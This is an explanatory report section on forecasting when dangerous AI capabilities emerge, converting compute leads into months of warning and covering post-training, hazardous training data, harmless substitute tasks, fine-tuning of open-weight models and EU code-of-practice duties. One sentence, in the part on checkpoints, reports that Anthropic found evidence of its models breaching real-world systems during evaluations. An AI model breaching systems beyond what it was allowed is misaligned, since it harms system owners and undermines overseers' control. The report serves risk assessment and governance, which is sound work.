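Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. If this continues, a compute lead of R gives a warning, in months, of

t = 12 · ln R / ln 5

Epoch AI gives a 90 percent interval of fourfold to sixfold for the yearly growth. The table converts the compute leads from the OpenLLaMA tests at all three rates:

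| Task | Compute lead | Warning at 4× a year (months) | At 5× | At 6× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9 | 5.6 | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| CoLA | 2.3 | 7.2 | 6.2 | 5.6 |
| GSM8K | 3.9 | 11.8 | 10.1 | 9.1 |
| MMLU | 4.3 | 12.6 | 10.9 | 9.8 |

The central estimate gives roughly 5 to 11 months of warning. The GSM8K figure would drop to about two months under the stricter rule that stops at the first failed forecast. Snell and colleagues acknowledge that high-stakes uses may need leads closer to the thousandfold lead OpenAI achieved when forecasting scores that were already rising. A lead of that size would give more than four years of warning.

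The warning period starts when the strongest model used in the forecast finishes training and ends when the first model with the ability finishes training. The second model may be in training for much of that time. Epoch AI estimates that training runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, and that frontier runs will reach this length around 2027. With a nine-month run and five months' warning, the developer would have started training the dangerous model four months before the forecast became possible. Even an 11-month warning would leave only two months before the run began.

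A developer could forecast an ability earlier by also using checkpoints from the run in progress. If the ability would appear only at the end of a nine-month run that uses compute at a steady rate, a 4.3-fold lead would allow a forecast after about two months. The developer could then strengthen its security or stop the run. Waiting until release would be risky, because a model can do damage before then. Axios reports that Anthropic found evidence of its models breaching real-world systems during evaluations.

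The growth rate could also change. Epoch AI finds that training runs have been getting about 1.4 times longer each year. If they stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year and the warning would be 6 to 14 months. Developers could cancel this effect by using more chips. Better training methods would shorten the warning, because a model could reach the predicted loss with less compute. If better methods halved the compute needed each year while compute itself grew fivefold, the warning would be about 3 to 8 months.

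### When progress comes from post-training

The conversion to months assumes that abilities improve because developers pretrain larger models. Much recent progress has come from reasoning models, which developers train with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. Since these models appeared in September 2024, the best score on Epoch AI's index of general capability has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year among models without this training.

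If the slower rate represents progress from pretraining, progress that takes 11 months at that rate would take less than 5 months at the faster one, and progress that takes 5 months would take about 2. These estimates are rough because models without reasoning training also receive other post-training, and an average over many tests may hide much faster progress on a particular skill such as hacking.

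In the worst case, reinforcement learning gives an existing base model the ability without changing its pretraining loss, so there is no warning. Even a new way of prompting can have a large effect. CSET gives the example of asking a model to think step by step, which greatly improved results on mathematical tasks without further training.

### The test and the training examples

Forecasting a dangerous ability requires the same materials as forecasting school mathematics: a series of checkpoints, a scored test and a set of training examples. A developer will usually have the checkpoints, while a government or outside researcher would have to ask for them. The checkpoints should be saved before safety training, because a model that refuses to answer scores zero even if it has the ability.

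Scoring the models is harder. The forecast for MMLU took 78 fine-tuned models. If a forecast of attack planning took as many, and each model wrote 50 plans, experts would have to grade 3,900 plans. It would also be impractical to repeat a trial like RAND's, which compares people who have the model's help with people who don't, 78 times. Cyber abilities are easier to score because a program can check whether an attack on a practice system succeeded.

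A score above chance may also be a poor measure of danger. A model that gets 30 percent on a four-option biology exam has passed the point of emergence but would be of almost no use to an attacker. There may therefore be extra time between emergence and serious harm, but an emergence law can't predict how much.

The most serious problem is that the training examples would themselves be dangerous. Several hundred correct, worked examples of a dangerous task would gather scattered knowledge in one place, and anyone who stole them could use them to fine-tune a model. The fine-tuned checkpoints would also need protection from theft, because the method works only if some of them gain part of the ability. Few people are qualified to write such examples, and they would have to do it by hand if no existing model could write them.

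To get an earlier warning, the forecaster would have to collect a larger amount of hazardous material, because weaker checkpoints need more examples.

### Harmless substitutes

A forecaster could avoid most of the danger by using a related but harmless task, such as answering questions about ordinary laboratory work instead of weapons, or finding bugs in practice programs instead of attacking real ones. The forecaster could share such data more freely and have many more people check it.

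However, the substitute may emerge at a different loss from the dangerous ability. At the LLaMA 2 rate of 2.6 times the compute per 0.1 nats, a difference of 0.1 nats amounts to seven months if compute grows fivefold a year. A forecast could therefore be exactly right about the substitute's elbow and still be wrong about the dangerous ability by more than the whole warning time on CommonsenseQA or CoLA.

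A real attack usually requires more skills than a harmless substitute task that tests one component, so models will often be able to do the substitute before they can carry out the attack. A forecast based on the substitute would then be too early, which wastes effort but leaves people prepared. The forecast would be too late if the substitute were harder than the dangerous task, or if it tested a skill that an attacker could do without.

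Filtering the pretraining text can also make forecasts based on a harmless substitute less reliable. If a developer removes text about weapons but keeps ordinary biology, a larger model may gain the harmless ability when forecast but the dangerous one much later, or not at all. A later model trained without the filter could gain the dangerous ability much sooner, with little change in the forecast from the substitute.

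A small set of real examples, kept in a secure facility, could provide a partial check. The forecaster would fine-tune the same checkpoints on, say, 300 real examples and 300 harmless ones and compare the two elbows. If the elbows were far apart, the harmless examples would be a poor substitute. If they were close, the result would be encouraging, but they could still separate as the fine-tuning data shrinks toward the few examples in a prompt.

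### What a fine-tuned model can already do

People need to know what someone could get a current model to do by fine-tuning it, as well as what larger models will do when prompted. The same experiments provide evidence on both, because the scores after fine-tuning on the full training set directly measure what the current model can do with that much fine-tuning.

Fine-tuned models can gain an ability years before prompted ones do. On CoLA, fine-tuning made up for a more than hundredfold difference in training compute, which is almost three years of growth at the current rate. On APPS, the forecast was that prompted models would gain the ability at about 325 billion parameters, but fine-tuning had already raised the scores of models with at most 70 billion.

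This matters immediately for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The developer of a closed model can refuse to fine-tune it on dangerous material, monitor its use and withdraw it. Once people have downloaded a model, the developer can do none of this, so a forecast that prompting will not bring out the ability for another 11 months offers little reassurance. When OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in 2025, it addressed this problem by deliberately fine-tuning them to be more capable in biology and cybersecurity and publishing an assessment of the risks.

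Assessing the strongest result an attacker could achieve calls for a different experiment from fitting an emergence law. It makes sense to use the best available data, reinforcement learning and tools. The evaluator does not need small subsets of the data or weak checkpoints, and does not have to extrapolate the result to a future model. If the model still fails, prompted models of the same kind are probably also some way from having the ability. However, CSET cautions that evaluations can generally show that an ability is present but not that it is absent. An attacker may have better examples or find a better training method.

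### Duties under the European code

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way for developers to comply with parts of the EU's AI Act, covers both forecasting and fine-tuning. The relevant text, available online as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, applies to developers of the most advanced models, a group its drafters expected to number about 5 to 15. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) explains how the company's practices align with the code and with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act.

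Developers who sign the code must assess risks from weapons of mass destruction, cyber attacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control over a model. For each risk, they define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. They must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and they must explain its assumptions and uncertainties.

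An emergence law could contribute to this estimate if a tier corresponded to a score on a test. The developer would convert the predicted loss into compute and compare it with its own training plans, which are a better guide than the industry's average growth rate. The code doesn't prescribe a method, and it allows surveys and forecasts made jointly with other developers. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reports that a European Commission taskforce of signatories has discussed combining companies' estimates into an industry-wide view. Developers who used emergence laws would have to convert their results into dates first, because losses from different model families aren't comparable.

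The chapter is more specific about fine-tuning. It requires evaluators to draw out a model's abilities at least as well as the relevant attackers could, and lists fine-tuning as one way to do so. It also requires developers to test their safeguards under adversarial pressure, and gives fine-tuning attacks as an example. The chapter suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. If an emergence forecast took 20 business days, it would use about a fifth of the five-month warning.

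When developers decide whether a risk is acceptable, they must include a safety margin that accounts for how accurate similar assessments have been. For emergence laws, this record is short and comes from much smaller models than those the code covers. The first OpenLLaMA model past the MMLU elbow took about 5·10²² FLOP to train, while Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4 took about 5·10²⁶, ten thousand times as much. A developer could start to close this gap by choosing harmless tasks that its current models fail and registering a forecast for each one before training the next model.
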